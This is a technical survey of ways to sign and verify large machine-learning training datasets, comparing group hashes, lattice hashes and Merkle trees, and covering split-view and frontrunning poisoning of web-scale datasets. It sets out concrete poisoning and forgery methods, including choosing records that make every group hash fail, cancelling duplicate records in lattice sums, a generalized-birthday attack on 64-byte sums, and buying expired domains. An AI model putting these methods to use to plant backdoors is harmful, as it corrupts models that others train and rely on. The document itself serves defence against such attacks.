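A practical scheme for a large dataset needs a rule for computing each record's groups from its number, because a full matrix for a billion records and a million groups would have 10<sup>15</sup> entries. *Partial integrity, authenticity and belongingness using modification-tolerant signature schemes* (Kamers, Zambonin and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction from 1985 that provides such a rule.

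The signer picks a prime number q and arranges q² groups in a grid of q columns and q rows, both numbered from 0. (Powers of primes also work, with a different arithmetic.) Each record's number, written in base q, has k digits c<sub>0</sub>, c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>k−1</sub>. In column x, the record joins the group in row

c<sub>0</sub> + c<sub>1</sub>x + c<sub>2</sub>x² + … + c<sub>k−1</sub>x<sup>k−1</sup> (mod q).

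Every record thus belongs to one group in each column, and the grid can hold up to q<sup>k</sup> records. Two different polynomials of this kind agree for at most k − 1 values of x, so two records share at most k − 1 groups. This means d altered records can appear in at most d(k − 1) of an unaltered record's q groups. If d(k − 1) is less than q, at least one of those groups contains no altered records, so the scheme tolerates up to d = ⌊(q − 1)/(k − 1)⌋ altered records.

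With k = 3, the smallest q that can hold a billion records is 1,009. Record 5,000,000, for instance, has the digits 405, 919 and 4, so it belongs to the group in row 405 of column 0, row 319 of column 1, row 241 of column 2, and so on through all 1,009 columns. The grid has 1,018,081 groups, whose hashes take up 33 MB, compared with 32 GB for a billion record hashes. The tolerance is 504, about twice the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues to plant a backdoor.

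The table shows the options for a billion records with 32-byte hashes. The figures are calculations from the published formulas, not measurements.

| Tolerance | q and k | Stored hashes | Size | Groups per record | Record hashes to process when signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (sets of 16 groups) | 33 | 1 KB | 16 | 0.5 TB |
| 4 | 25 and 7 | 625 | 20 KB | 25 | 0.8 TB |
| 15 | 64 and 5 | 4,096 | 131 KB | 64 | 2 TB |
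| 59 | 179 and 4 | 32,041 | 1 MB | 179 | 5.7 TB |
| 250 | 751 and 4 | 564,001 | 18 MB | 751 | 24 TB |
| 504 | 1,009 and 3 | 1,018,081 | 33 MB | 1,009 | 32 TB |
| no limit | one hash per record | 1 billion | 32 GB | – | – |

Storing fewer hashes takes a lot of computation. At a tolerance of 504, the signer has to feed each 32-byte record hash into 1,009 groups, for a total of 32 TB of input. A program can do this without storing the 32 TB by reading the records once, keeping a million unfinished group hashes in about 100 MB of memory, and adding each record's hash to its groups as it goes.

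By the cost formula in the 2015 paper, the signer also hashes the data themselves twice, once block by block and once as a whole. For 4 KiB records, the signer hashes about 40 TB in total, which takes 11 hours at one gigabyte per second. Building a Merkle tree over the same records takes about 70 minutes. Locating a mismatch later takes roughly as much work as signing, although several machines can share the columns.

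A better construction could cut the polynomial construction's 33 MB to about a quarter at best, because Hu and Zhang's bound requires at least 505² = 255,025 hashes for a tolerance of 504. Constructions with the best order of growth do not necessarily need fewer hashes at this size. The one that Idalino and colleagues recommend for moderate tolerances could need up to 5.3 million.

### When a Merkle tree is the better choice

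The tolerance of 504 changes is a worst case. If 3,000 changes fell at random, the same hashes would almost certainly still locate them all exactly, because the changes would be very unlikely to spoil all 1,009 groups of any unaltered record.

The rule that assigns records to groups is public, so an attacker doesn't have to choose records at random. Any 1,009 consecutive records whose numbers differ only in the last digit, c<sub>0</sub>, occupy all 1,009 rows in every column, so together they belong to every group. A trivial change to each of these records, which take up about 4 MB, would make every group hash fail to match. The attacker could then alter 250 other records, and the check could not clear any record. Shuffling the record numbers before signing would protect against accidental damage to one stretch of a disk, but not against an attacker who knows the shuffle.

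The same attack would achieve nothing against a full list of leaf hashes, because the auditor would find 1,259 mismatches. A Merkle tree also takes much less computation and doesn't require the signer to guess the size of the attack. Its 32 GB of leaf hashes add less than 1% to a dataset of 4 KiB records, and an untrusted server can hold them. The Merkle tree therefore looks like the better choice for most large datasets.

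Group hashes make more sense when nobody can be relied on to keep 32 GB of reference hashes. If an intruder deletes the list of leaf hashes, the auditor has only the root, which can detect changes but not locate them. The group hashes fit in a 33 MB file, so it is easier to keep many copies of them or send them with the data. A Merkle tree cut down to about the same size, with one stored hash per 1,024 records, would leave up to 256,000 suspect records after 250 changes, whereas the group hashes would leave exactly 250. A developer who doesn't mind discarding all 256,000 can use the cut-down tree and avoid the extra hours of hashing that group hashes need.

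Combining the two ideas saves little storage. If the signer first bundles the records into blocks of 1,024, there are fewer than a million blocks, and hashing them in groups takes almost no time. But the plain list of block hashes is only 31 MB, and groups with a tolerance of about 250 blocks would reduce it to 8 MB.

### Repairing a block by guessing

The 2019 scheme can sometimes also restore the original data. When no more than d blocks have changed, each changed block is in at least one group whose other blocks are unchanged. The checker can therefore try every possible value for that block, recomputing the group hash each time, until the hash matches the signed one.

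There are about 2.1 million possible blocks of up to 20 bits, and Idalino and colleagues confirmed by computation that no two have the same SHA-256 hash. Twenty bits is two and a half bytes, enough for a label or a small number. The work of repairing a block doubles with every extra bit. Kamers and colleagues repaired a one-byte block in about 0.6 seconds and a two-byte block in 2.1 seconds, but they estimate that five bytes would take 80 days, so repairing a 4 KiB record this way is not feasible.

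Making blocks small enough to repair also increases their number. In one example in the 2019 paper, a signer splits a 1 GB file into single bytes and protects it with 625 group hashes, which produces a signature of about 20 KB. The scheme then tolerates at most four changed bytes, so changing all five letters of one word exceeds the limit.

Error-correcting codes, which add redundant data to a message so that a program can rebuild damaged parts, can repair larger blocks. Idalino and colleagues considered signing the message and attaching such a code. They preferred group hashes because these can still show that some blocks are unchanged when more than d have changed, and because an unmodified message needs no decoding. They describe the two approaches as similarly compact, but by their own formulas a Reed–Solomon code, a common type, takes much less space. It needs two check blocks for every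 block it can repair. Repairing up to 504 records of 4 KiB each would therefore take about 4 MB of check blocks, compared with 33 MB of group hashes, and the code would restore the altered records as well as locate them. But computing the check blocks for a billion records would require a great deal of processing.

### Tests on real files

The 2019 paper left implementation to future work. Kamers and colleagues have since written an open-source version in Python and tested it on a laptop processor with the signature scheme ML-DSA at three security levels and with six hash functions. The choice of signature scheme had little effect on speed, and BLAKE2b was the fastest hash function. The table gives some of their results for text files, using 64-byte BLAKE2b hashes. The signing times exclude splitting the file and building the matrix, and the last column gives the time to locate one altered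 block.

| Tolerance | Blocks | Group hashes | File size | Signature size | Signing | Locating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 15 | 8.2 KB | 3.4 KB | 8 ms | 48 ms |
| 7 | 4,096 | 256 | 8.2 KB | 18.9 KB | 48 ms | 172 ms |
| 63 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8.2 KB | 265 KB | 571 ms | 2,201 ms |
| 4 | 28,561 | 169 | 57 KB | 13.3 KB | 247 ms | 2,048 ms |

When nothing had changed, checking took less than half a millisecond in every case. The row with a tolerance of 63 shows the limit that Hu and Zhang proved. That setting uses as many group hashes as there are blocks, so a plain list of block hashes would take no more space and would locate any number of changes.

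These files have about two bytes per block, which suggests a single character on each line. In one of their changes to the scheme, Kamers and colleagues join the blocks in each group directly, instead of hashing each block first and joining the hashes. This made signing 55 times faster on average, which is plausible when the blocks are much shorter than their hashes. For 4 KiB records, the change would make signing slower. At a tolerance of 504, the signer would have to feed each full record, rather than its hash, into 1,009 groups, for a total of about 4,100 TB instead of 32 TB.

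Idalino and colleagues had also pointed out a risk in skipping the block hashes. In the 12-block example, blocks 1 and 4 are adjacent in group 1. If an attacker moves the last word of block 1 to the start of block 4, the joined text stays the same, so group 1 still matches and the check clears both blocks even though both have changed. The signer can prevent this by marking where each block ends or by using fixed-length blocks. Kamers and colleagues cite a 2024 thesis that found no loss of security from skipping the block hashes.

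The implementation splits plain text into lines, CSV tables into rows or cells, and XML, JSON and PDF files into their internal elements. It cuts images into square tiles. Changing the length of a line of text does not affect the other lines, but adding or deleting a line shifts all later lines into different groups. One visible edit to a PDF can alter several internal elements, so Kamers and colleagues recommend a higher tolerance for PDFs.

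Deletions cause more trouble with group hashes than with a full list of leaf hashes, because a verifier cannot match a single record against a group hash. If somebody removes the first of a billion records, nearly every group will fail. Assigning groups by a permanent identifier instead of by position would solve this, because a missing record would then affect only its own groups and count as one change. For datasets that grow, *Embedding cover-free families and cryptographical applications* (Idalino and Moura, 2018) constructs families that a signer can enlarge in both the number of blocks and the tolerance.

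Neither the 2015 experiments, which used documents of up to 1 MB, nor those of Kamers and colleagues used a training dataset. Kamers and colleagues mention machine learning only as a common use of CSV files. Their largest reported test had 28,561 blocks, about 35,000 times fewer than a billion. Their table of ready-made parameters stops at q = 64, which would allow a tolerance of 15 for a billion records, too low for even the smallest reported backdoors.

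### Checking one record without the rest

Kamers and colleagues also propose *belongingness*, a way to check a single block against the signature without downloading the whole dataset. When the user asks about a block, the server sends the signed list of group hashes and all the other blocks in one of that block's groups. The user puts the block in its place among them, computes the group hash and compares it with the signed one. If another block in the group has changed on the server, the comparison fails and the server tries a different group. The cover-free property ensures that one of the groups will work if at most d other blocks have changed.

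In their test with 10,000 blocks, the server had to send 909 other blocks, or 2,725 when two blocks on the server had changed. This number grows quickly with the size of the dataset. Under the polynomial construction, each group contains up to q<sup>k−1</sup> blocks, so with a billion records and a tolerance of 504, the user would need about 1.02 million other records to check one, or 4.2 GB at 4 KiB each. In the 2019 version, the server could instead send 33 MB of record hashes and another 33 MB of group hashes. An inclusion proof from a Merkle tree allows the same check with 960 bytes.

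Kamers and colleagues compare their method with two others, neither of which uses a Merkle tree. They list public logs of website certificates as a possible application because, they say, users must otherwise download every certificate to check one. But those logs already use the inclusion proofs of RFC 9162.

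## Checking a dataset merged from many sources

Suppose a developer trains a model on film reviews from a university, a magazine and a discussion forum, and each provider signs its own reviews. The training program shuffles all the reviews together, so a minibatch of 64 might hold 30 from the university, 25 from the magazine and nine from the forum. Nobody has signed that combination, and the program scatters the reviews covered by the university's signature across thousands of minibatches.

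An ordinary hash function gives the signed value only if it processes the records in the signer's order, and a Merkle root also depends on the order of the leaves. To recompute the university's hash during training, the program would have to store every record's hash until the last one arrived, then put them in the signer's order. A *lattice hash* gives the same value in any order, so the program can add each record to a running hash as it arrives, then discard the record.

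### Adding hashes together

The idea dates from 1997, when Bellare and Micciancio, in *A New Paradigm for Collision-Free Hashing*, proposed hashing each block of a message separately and combining the results with a simple operation. In a lattice hash the operation is addition. The signer hashes each record to a row of numbers between 0 and 65,535 (16 bits each), then adds the rows column by column and drops any overflow:

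LtHash({M<sub>1</sub>, …, M<sub>k</sub>}) = h(M<sub>1</sub>) + h(M<sub>2</sub>) + … + h(M<sub>k</sub>) (mod 2<sup>16</sup> in each column)

Here is a toy version with three columns.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of review 1 | 40,000 | 12,345 | 60,001 |
| Hash of review 2 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 9,000 |
| Hash of review 3 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Plain sum | 71,000 | 69,345 | 72,001 |
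| Lattice hash (plain sum minus 65,536) | 5,464 | 3,809 | 6,465 |

If somebody rewrites review 2 and its hash becomes 11,111, 22,222 and 33,333, the lattice hash changes to 52,111, 41,567 and 30,798.

The lattice hashes of two separate sets add up to the lattice hash of the combined set. A thousand GPUs can therefore each sum the hashes of the records they load and add their totals at the end. The owner of a dataset can also replace a record by subtracting its old hash and adding the new one, without reading the other records. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* describes LtHash, a version the company built for this kind of update. Its servers pass configuration changes to one another, and each server can check its updated copy against a signed hash. A server could update a Merkle root quickly too, but it would have to keep the whole tree in memory.

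XOR compares two hashes bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. It is even simpler than addition and also gives the same result in any order, but Bellare and Micciancio showed that it is insecure. An attacker with two versions of each of a few hundred blocks can solve a system of linear equations to find a choice of versions that produces a desired hash. For addition, they proved that finding a collision is as hard as a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof treats h as an ideal hash function and does not establish how many columns a sum needs in practice.

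### Why each record needs its own number

An attacker could add 65,536 copies of one record, such as a poisoned review, to a signed dataset, and the check would still pass. The copies increase each column by 65,536 times some whole number, which is zero in 16-bit arithmetic, so the lattice hash stays the same.

Other combinations need fewer copies. *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (Maitin-Shepard, Tibouchi and Aranha, 2016) applied lattice reduction, a standard method for finding short vectors, to sums of hashes. For a 1,600-bit sum, about 230 hash computations are enough to find two different collections that have the same total and contain no record more than 15,000 times. By the paper's formula, a 64-byte sum would take about 130 hash computations, with no record appearing more than about 230 times. RunTime Machines' *lthash-rs* (2023), an independent version of LtHash, carries a warning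 about repeated elements.

The remedy is to hash each record together with a number, as Bellare and Micciancio did with each block and its position. Two copies of a record with different numbers then have unrelated hashes, which no longer cancel. The number can be a position or a permanent identifier, but it has to stay with the record when the dataset is shuffled.

The program must also reject any number it has already seen in the same pass. Otherwise the attacker can copy the number along with the record, and the 65,536 copies cancel as before. A table with one bit per record is enough to track which numbers have appeared, and takes 125 MB for a billion records.

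### How Sentry checks shuffled minibatches

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, apply lattice hashing to training data on the GPU, the processor that also trains the model. The system works as follows:

1. Each provider hashes its records, adds up the hashes and signs the total through Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to online identities.
2. Each record carries its label, its own hash and the ID of its source.
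3. The training program loads a shuffled minibatch into GPU memory, where Sentry hashes every record again.
4. Sentry groups the new hashes by source, adds up each group and adds the result to a running sum for that source.
5. The minibatch goes on to the usual steps, such as cropping and rotating images, and then to the model.
6. After the last minibatch, Sentry compares each running sum with the provider's signed total and checks the signatures.

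With three providers, the program keeps three running sums, however many records there are. Sentry hashes the data after it reaches GPU memory, so it detects changes an attacker made on the hosting platform, in transit or on the user's disk. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the attacker has not compromised the user's software.

Each running sum is 64 bytes long and holds 32 16-bit numbers, packed four at a time into 64-bit integers. If two of these integers were simply added, overflow from one number could carry into the next. Sentry therefore adds the odd-numbered and even-numbered 16-bit numbers separately, clears the overflow and combines the results. Adding two hashes takes eight GPU threads, each of which adds one pair of 64-bit integers.

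When Sentry hashes a model, it includes each block's number in that block's hash. For datasets, Gan and Ghodsi describe a hash of the raw data, such as the pixel values of an image, and mention neither a record number nor the label. A system built to that description would accept the 65,536 extra copies. It would also miss an attacker who only flips labels, as Dahme did with the truck recordings. Hashing the identifier, label and content together would fix both problems.

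The signer and checker must also hash the same raw data. Two programs may decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixels, so both sides need the same decoder. Padding, the filler that makes all texts in a minibatch the same length, causes a similar problem. Gan and Ghodsi set the size of the hashed block for text to this padded length. If the padding is included in the hash, a text's hash depends on the longest text in its minibatch, and the total will change with every shuffle. A provider can avoid this by hashing the text without padding.

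### Speed and storage

Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on the training sets of CIFAR-10 (50,000 small images) and HellaSwag (40,000 short texts). They divided each dataset among 16 sources and compared Sentry, running on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, with a pipeline running on a 64-core processor. Sentry's whole pipeline, including loading and image processing, was up to 27 times faster for CIFAR-10 and up to 10 times faster for HellaSwag. They report that authentication alone was up to 180 times faster.

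With minibatches of 32, authentication took 41% of the processor pipeline's time for CIFAR-10 and 76% for HellaSwag. On the GPU, it took 13% and 5% for the same datasets. Raising the number of sources from 1 to 128 lengthened authentication by only 15%, and checking all 128 signatures took 128 milliseconds.

Storing a hash and a source ID for each record added 6.5% to the size of CIFAR-10 and 5% to that of HellaSwag. For CIFAR-10, that is about 200 bytes per 3,072-byte image. A 64-byte hash would add only 2.1%, so the file perhaps stores the hashes as text. In a compact binary format, the overhead for CIFAR-10 would be about a third as large.

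These datasets are small. CIFAR-10's training images take up 154 MB, and a billion records of 4 KiB would take up nearly 27,000 times as much. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, roughly a terabyte of text, which is nearly 7,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training images.

Hashing speed is probably not the obstacle at that scale. Training a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 78 billion arithmetic operations per token, so a GPU that performs 400 trillion operations per second processes roughly 5,000 tokens, or 20 KB of text, each second. Even a slow hash function can keep up. Sentry's speedups matter more for small image models, which process data much faster.

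The format of the data is a bigger problem. Language model developers usually convert text to token numbers before training and join several documents into one long sequence, so the GPU never holds a record in the form that the provider hashed. Either the provider has to sign the converted text or someone has to vouch for the conversion.

### From a failed sum to the altered record

When a source's sum fails, the developer knows the problem is in that source's records. If 128 providers supplied a billion records in equal shares, that leaves about 7.8 million records to check. An attacker can widen the search to the whole dataset by changing one record from each source, which makes all 128 sums fail.

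In a few simple cases, the checker can use the sum to find the tampered record. If an attacker has inserted exactly one record, the difference between the computed and signed sums is that record's hash, and a single pass through the data will find it. A single flipped label is almost as easy to locate if the label is part of the hash, because the checker can try the other possible labels for each record until one corrects the sum. With 250 altered records, there are far too many combinations to try.

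In general, the checker needs a signed hash for each record, and Gan and Ghodsi's storage estimate assumes that the signed file contains these hashes. The program can then compare each record with its hash as the record loads and identify the altered ones. It can do this before the model learns from them, which is not possible with the sum.

The sum is complete only after the program has loaded every record. Developers often train language models on most of their data just once, so a failed check would appear at the end of the run, after the model has learned from the altered records. The developer would then have to find those records and train again, at least from the last copy of the model saved before training reached them. Computing the sums in a separate pass before training would give an earlier warning, but an intruder could still change the files between the two passes.

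A running sum also matches the signed total only if the program loads every record exactly once. In practice there are several reasons why it might not:

- Many training programs drop the last minibatch if it is not full. CIFAR-10 makes 390 full minibatches of 128, with 80 images left over, so the sums would fail even though nobody had touched the data.
- A developer may use only part of a source. The program then has to hash the unused records as well and add them to the sum.
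- A developer may repeat a good source several times. The program can start a new sum for each pass, but if some records appear more often than others, it has to keep count of each one.

### Why 64 bytes are too few

LtHash, from Facebook (now Meta), produces 2 KB sums, each made of 1,024 numbers of 16 bits. According to comments in its source code (Meta, 2025), this version has over 200 bits of security, meaning the best known attack would take more than 2<sup>200</sup> steps. The code will not compile with fewer than 1,000 numbers per sum. Gan and Ghodsi say they follow this code, but their sums have only 32 numbers.

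An ordinary 64-byte hash is very secure because finding a collision takes about 2<sup>256</sup> steps. A 64-byte sum of hashes is much weaker because an attacker can adjust many records independently and look for changes that cancel out. *A Generalized Birthday Problem* (Wagner, 2002) describes an efficient way to find such changes.

Suppose an intruder plants 250 poisoned records, which makes the sum wrong. The intruder picks 65,536 other records and prepares about a billion harmless variants of each, which takes only 30 places in the text where either of two spellings or spacings will do. The intruder then looks for pairs of variants whose hashes together have the right first 30 bits, joins those pairs into fours that also have the right next 30 bits, and continues in this way. After 16 rounds, the intruder has found one variant of each of the 65,536 records that together correct the entire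 512-bit sum, so the provider's original signature is valid for the altered dataset.

For k records and an n-bit sum, the work is about k × 2<sup>n/(1 + log<sub>2</sub> k)</sup> steps when k is a power of two. For a 64-byte sum this comes to:

| Harmless records the attacker adjusts | Approximate steps |
|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>65</sup> |
| 1,024 | 2<sup>57</sup> |
| 65,536 | 2<sup>46</sup> |
| 1,048,576 | 2<sup>44</sup> |

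At a billion steps a second, 2<sup>46</sup> steps take about 20 hours. The formula ignores constant factors, and the attack also needs a lot of memory to record which variants went into each partial result. *Wagner's k-Tree Revisited* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that memory requirement by discarding this record and recovering it afterwards, which takes modestly more time. The paper names LtHash among the hashes open to this kind of attack.

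Numbering the records does not help here, because the intruder leaves each record in its place. One of the designs Wagner attacked was a storage system that added up 256-bit hashes of numbered blocks. He used a further flaw in how the system hashed each block to construct data with a chosen hash in about 2<sup>28</sup> steps, and called the design "thoroughly broken".

A dishonest provider has an even easier task than an intruder because the provider can prepare two versions of a dataset together, sign the harmless one and deliver the other. Tang, Sun and Gong (2025), in *On the Regularity of the Generalized Birthday Problem*, found an attack for this case that takes on the order of √n × 2<sup>√(2n)</sup> steps for an n-bit sum. A 64-byte sum would take about 2<sup>37</sup> steps, or a couple of minutes at a billion steps a second. A 2 KB sum would take about 2<sup>188</sup>, which is a little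 below Meta's figure but still far too many to compute.

The 64-byte sums can therefore detect accidental damage, but they are not a reliable defense against a capable attacker. The 64-byte hashes of individual records are still as strong as any other hash, so a signed list of them would be safe.

Switching to 2 KB sums would be practical. The running sums for 128 sources would occupy 262 KB, and hashing a 4 KiB record would take roughly twice as much work because the hash function must produce 2 KB of output from it. Gan and Ghodsi measured performance with the shorter sums, so a secure version would be slower than they report.

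Elliptic curves offer a shorter alternative. Maitin-Shepard and colleagues turn each record's hash into a point on a curve and add the points. The sum gives 128-bit security in about 32 bytes, and copies of a record do not cancel out in any realistic number. Their program handled over 3 million elements a second on a 2015-era processor, so a billion would take under six minutes, not counting the time to read and hash long records. A large quantum computer could break this scheme, which rules it out for a signer who chose a signature such as ML-DSA to resist quantum computers.

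### One Merkle root per source

A developer can ask each provider for a signed Merkle root instead of using lattice hashes. The developer then lists every source in a joint manifest, with its root, number of records and provider's public key, and signs the manifest. Providers can use an existing format for their part. C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for signed records of origin, recommends in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* protecting a single-file dataset with a signed credential that contains the file's hash.

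Before training, the program obtains the leaf hashes from each provider or any other server, rebuilds the trees and compares their roots with the signed ones. This takes about a minute for a billion records at one gigabyte per second, because the program reads only hashes. During training, each record arrives with its source and number. The program hashes the record, looks up the matching leaf hash and rejects the record if the two differ. This also works when the records are shuffled, because the program can look up the hashes in any order.

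The table compares the two designs for a billion records from 128 sources.

| | One 2 KB lattice sum per source | One Merkle root per source |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sums or roots | 262 KB | 4 KB |
| Reference hashes needed during training | none | 32 GB |
| A failed check points to | about 7.8 million records | one record |
| Time of the check | after the last record | before each record's use |
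| Training on part of a source | needs the hashes of unused records | needs nothing extra |
| Records left out or repeated | changes the sum | needs a separate count |

The 32 GB of leaf hashes must be stored where an intruder can't edit them, such as in the memory of the training machines, which can split the list. If memory is short, the program can keep only the tree nodes that cover 1,024 records each in memory, about 31 MB, and store a ten-hash inclusion proof next to each record. The proofs add 320 bytes per record, or 8% for records of 4 KiB.

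For training data, the Merkle design seems better in most cases. It finds an altered record in time to leave it out, and it uses only standard hash functions. Lattice sums are more useful where the data change constantly, as in Facebook's configuration system, or where the checker has no room for a list of hashes. They also show that the program has used every record, though a developer could also confirm this with a one-bit table like the one for repeated numbers.

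Either design needs the joint manifest. Without it, an intruder could add a 129th source of poisoned records and sign it with their own key. All 129 signatures would be valid, and the program would have no record that there should be only 128. An intruder could also remove a whole source, and the remaining 127 would pass.

### Sources that sign nothing

Most websites do not sign their text, so a merged dataset will usually contain unsigned sources. A few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to compromise a model. If the program skips the check for unsigned sources, an attacker who can write to just one of them can put all the poisoned documents there, even if the other 127 out of 128 sources are signed.

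If a source's data is unsigned, the developer can hash it on arrival and sign the root hash. The program can then detect and locate later changes to that data, just as it can for any other source. The developer's signature doesn't show whether anyone changed the data before it was signed.

The manifest should therefore record who signed each root. For models, *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) similarly distinguishes an integrity claim, which states that a model has a certain hash, as attested by a certain party, from a provenance claim, which describes the process that produced the model. A developer that crawls a forum can make an integrity claim about the files it received and a provenance claim about its own crawl, but it cannot make claims on the forum's behalf.

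The manifest should also list which sources must have a provider's signature. Otherwise an intruder can replace the magazine's original reviews with altered ones and delete its signature, and the program will treat the magazine as a source that never signed.

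## When web pages change after a dataset lists them

Hashing unsigned data on arrival works if the developer receives the data once and keeps it. But many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and every user has to download the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years later. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that the non-profit research group's datasets contain captions and links but no images. Publishers choose this form because of copyright, privacy and storage costs. The images behind LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion addresses, would take up several hundred terabytes. Two people who use the same list at different times can end up with different pictures.

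### Expired domains

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker could exploit datasets that list web addresses. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what the old addresses return. The list and its captions stay the same, but every later download includes the new owner's pictures. The paper calls this *split-view poisoning*, because the dataset's publisher and its users see different content at the same address.

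The researchers measured the exposure by looking up every domain name in ten datasets in May and August 2022, then checking which expired names were for sale and at what price. The table gives their results. The shares for sale are minimums, and the image counts are calculated from them.

| Dataset | Released | Addresses | On expired domains | For sale for $1,000 in total | Images | Exact image hashes |
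|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 | added after the study |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% | 450,000 | added after the study |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% | 250,000 | added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 | no |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 | added after the study |
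| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 | added after the study |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 | added after the study |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 | no |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 | yes |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 | yes |

Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired. Even $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively.

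Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attacker could do harm by changing only the images and leaving the captions alone. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they chose 1,000 images whose captions contained a certain word, such as "apple", and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. They did this for ten words and trained a model on the result. For 60% of the words, the model classified the unrelated picture as the thing the word named. A similar attack made an image filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe in 90% of cases. Each attack replaced 0.00025% of the dataset's images, all on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000.

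They also bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning only an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no evidence that anyone had done so. In CC3M, only one domain with more than ten images had both a new owner and visibly different pictures, and its owner was a domain reseller showing advertisements.

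Reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets without standard integrity checks. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, including three released without hashes after the paper first appeared.

### A hash beside each address

The proposed defence is to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image next to its address and caption. The user's download program hashes every image it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match the published one. Each image has its own hash, so a mismatch identifies one altered image and leaves the others usable. For 5.5 billion images, the hashes take up about 177 GB.

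A list of links needs record-level hashes more than an ordinary dataset does. Some links are always dead, so no user has the complete dataset. A single hash or Merkle root recomputed from the download would therefore fail for everyone. Group hashes would fail too, because the number of missing and changed images far exceeds any practical tolerance.

The publisher should also sign the list to protect it from intruders. Carlini and colleagues exclude that threat by assuming that the publisher is honest and the list is intact.

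A hash protects a dataset only if it covers the right data and someone checks it. LAION-5B originally came with hashes of each image's address and caption, which stay the same when the image changes. FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes of the images themselves, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them. About three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains came from a single program, img2dataset, so they added an optional hash check to it.

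It also matters when the publisher computes the hashes. In its announcement of Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its dataset, LAION (2024) says it computed the image hashes in early 2023 in response to the poisoning study, but the links come from web crawls up to September 2022. If an attacker bought a domain in between, the hash would match the attacker's picture. Pictures often change over such a period. When Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with a copy they downloaded the following April, they counted 175 million modified images, or 43%. Nobody had kept the original files, so they compared embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the images, instead of exact hashes. They inspected a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious.

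Re-LAION-5B lists 5.5 billion images and relies on MD5 hashes to keep unknown pictures out. MD5 is weak because an attacker can create two pictures with the same hash, but someone who buys a domain today would have to match the hash of a picture somebody else made, which is still infeasible. Only someone who already controlled a website in early 2023 could have prepared a colliding pair, and the SHA-256 hashes that Carlini and colleagues say LAION also released would reveal if one picture had been swapped for the other.

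LAION also used the hashes to remove links to known abuse images. It compared the hashes with lists supplied by child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links without anyone having to open them. People still use the cleaned dataset, and LAION's Hugging Face page for one part of it shows 1,781 downloads in a single month.

### The cost of harmless mismatches

Websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures, which changes the hashes in a way that no canonical form can undo.

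Carlini and colleagues measured these changes in CC3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. When they downloaded the 3.3 million images again in 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who discarded every mismatch would lose 62% of the available images and keep a third of the original dataset. If images disappear or change at a steady rate, that is a loss of about 20% a year. A list of a billion images would shrink to about 800 million usable ones after one year and 330 million after five. These estimates are rough because they rest on one fairly small dataset.

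Almost none of the discarded images would be poisoned. An attacker who spent $1,000 on CC3M would control about 2,600 images, so only about one mismatch in 700 would be the attacker's. The hashes can be used to identify which images changed but not which changes matter, and nobody can inspect 1.8 million pictures by hand. LAION made its hashes optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

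*Perceptual hashes*, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, would avoid most of these losses, and COYO-700M includes them. They don't stop a deliberate attack, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

Another option is to check whether the domain has changed owners. When Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks, they treated a changed image as suspicious only if its domain had also changed hands. A download program could apply the same rule and keep changed images from domains that still have their original owner. This would probably save most of the 1.8 million images and still stop an attacker who buys expired domains, though not one who breaks into a website. It would also require looking up the owners of millions of domains, 5.6 million for LAION-400M.

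A publisher could instead compute new hashes every year. That would reduce mismatches, but each time the publisher would be approving whatever the websites showed that day.

### Pages altered before the snapshot

The second weakness affects datasets built from scheduled copies of websites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and instead publishes snapshots, twice a month for the English edition. The snapshot programs copy articles in a fixed order, so an outsider can predict when they will reach a given one, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker can edit the article shortly before then. Even if an editor soon reverses the change, the snapshot keeps the altered text permanently. The paper calls this *frontrunning poisoning*.

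Carlini and colleagues estimated the danger from Wikipedia's public edit history, without making any edits themselves. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour. From this and the uncertainty about timing, they calculated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English edition would get into a snapshot. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Limits on how fast one person can edit would keep an attacker from altering nearly that large a share of all articles.

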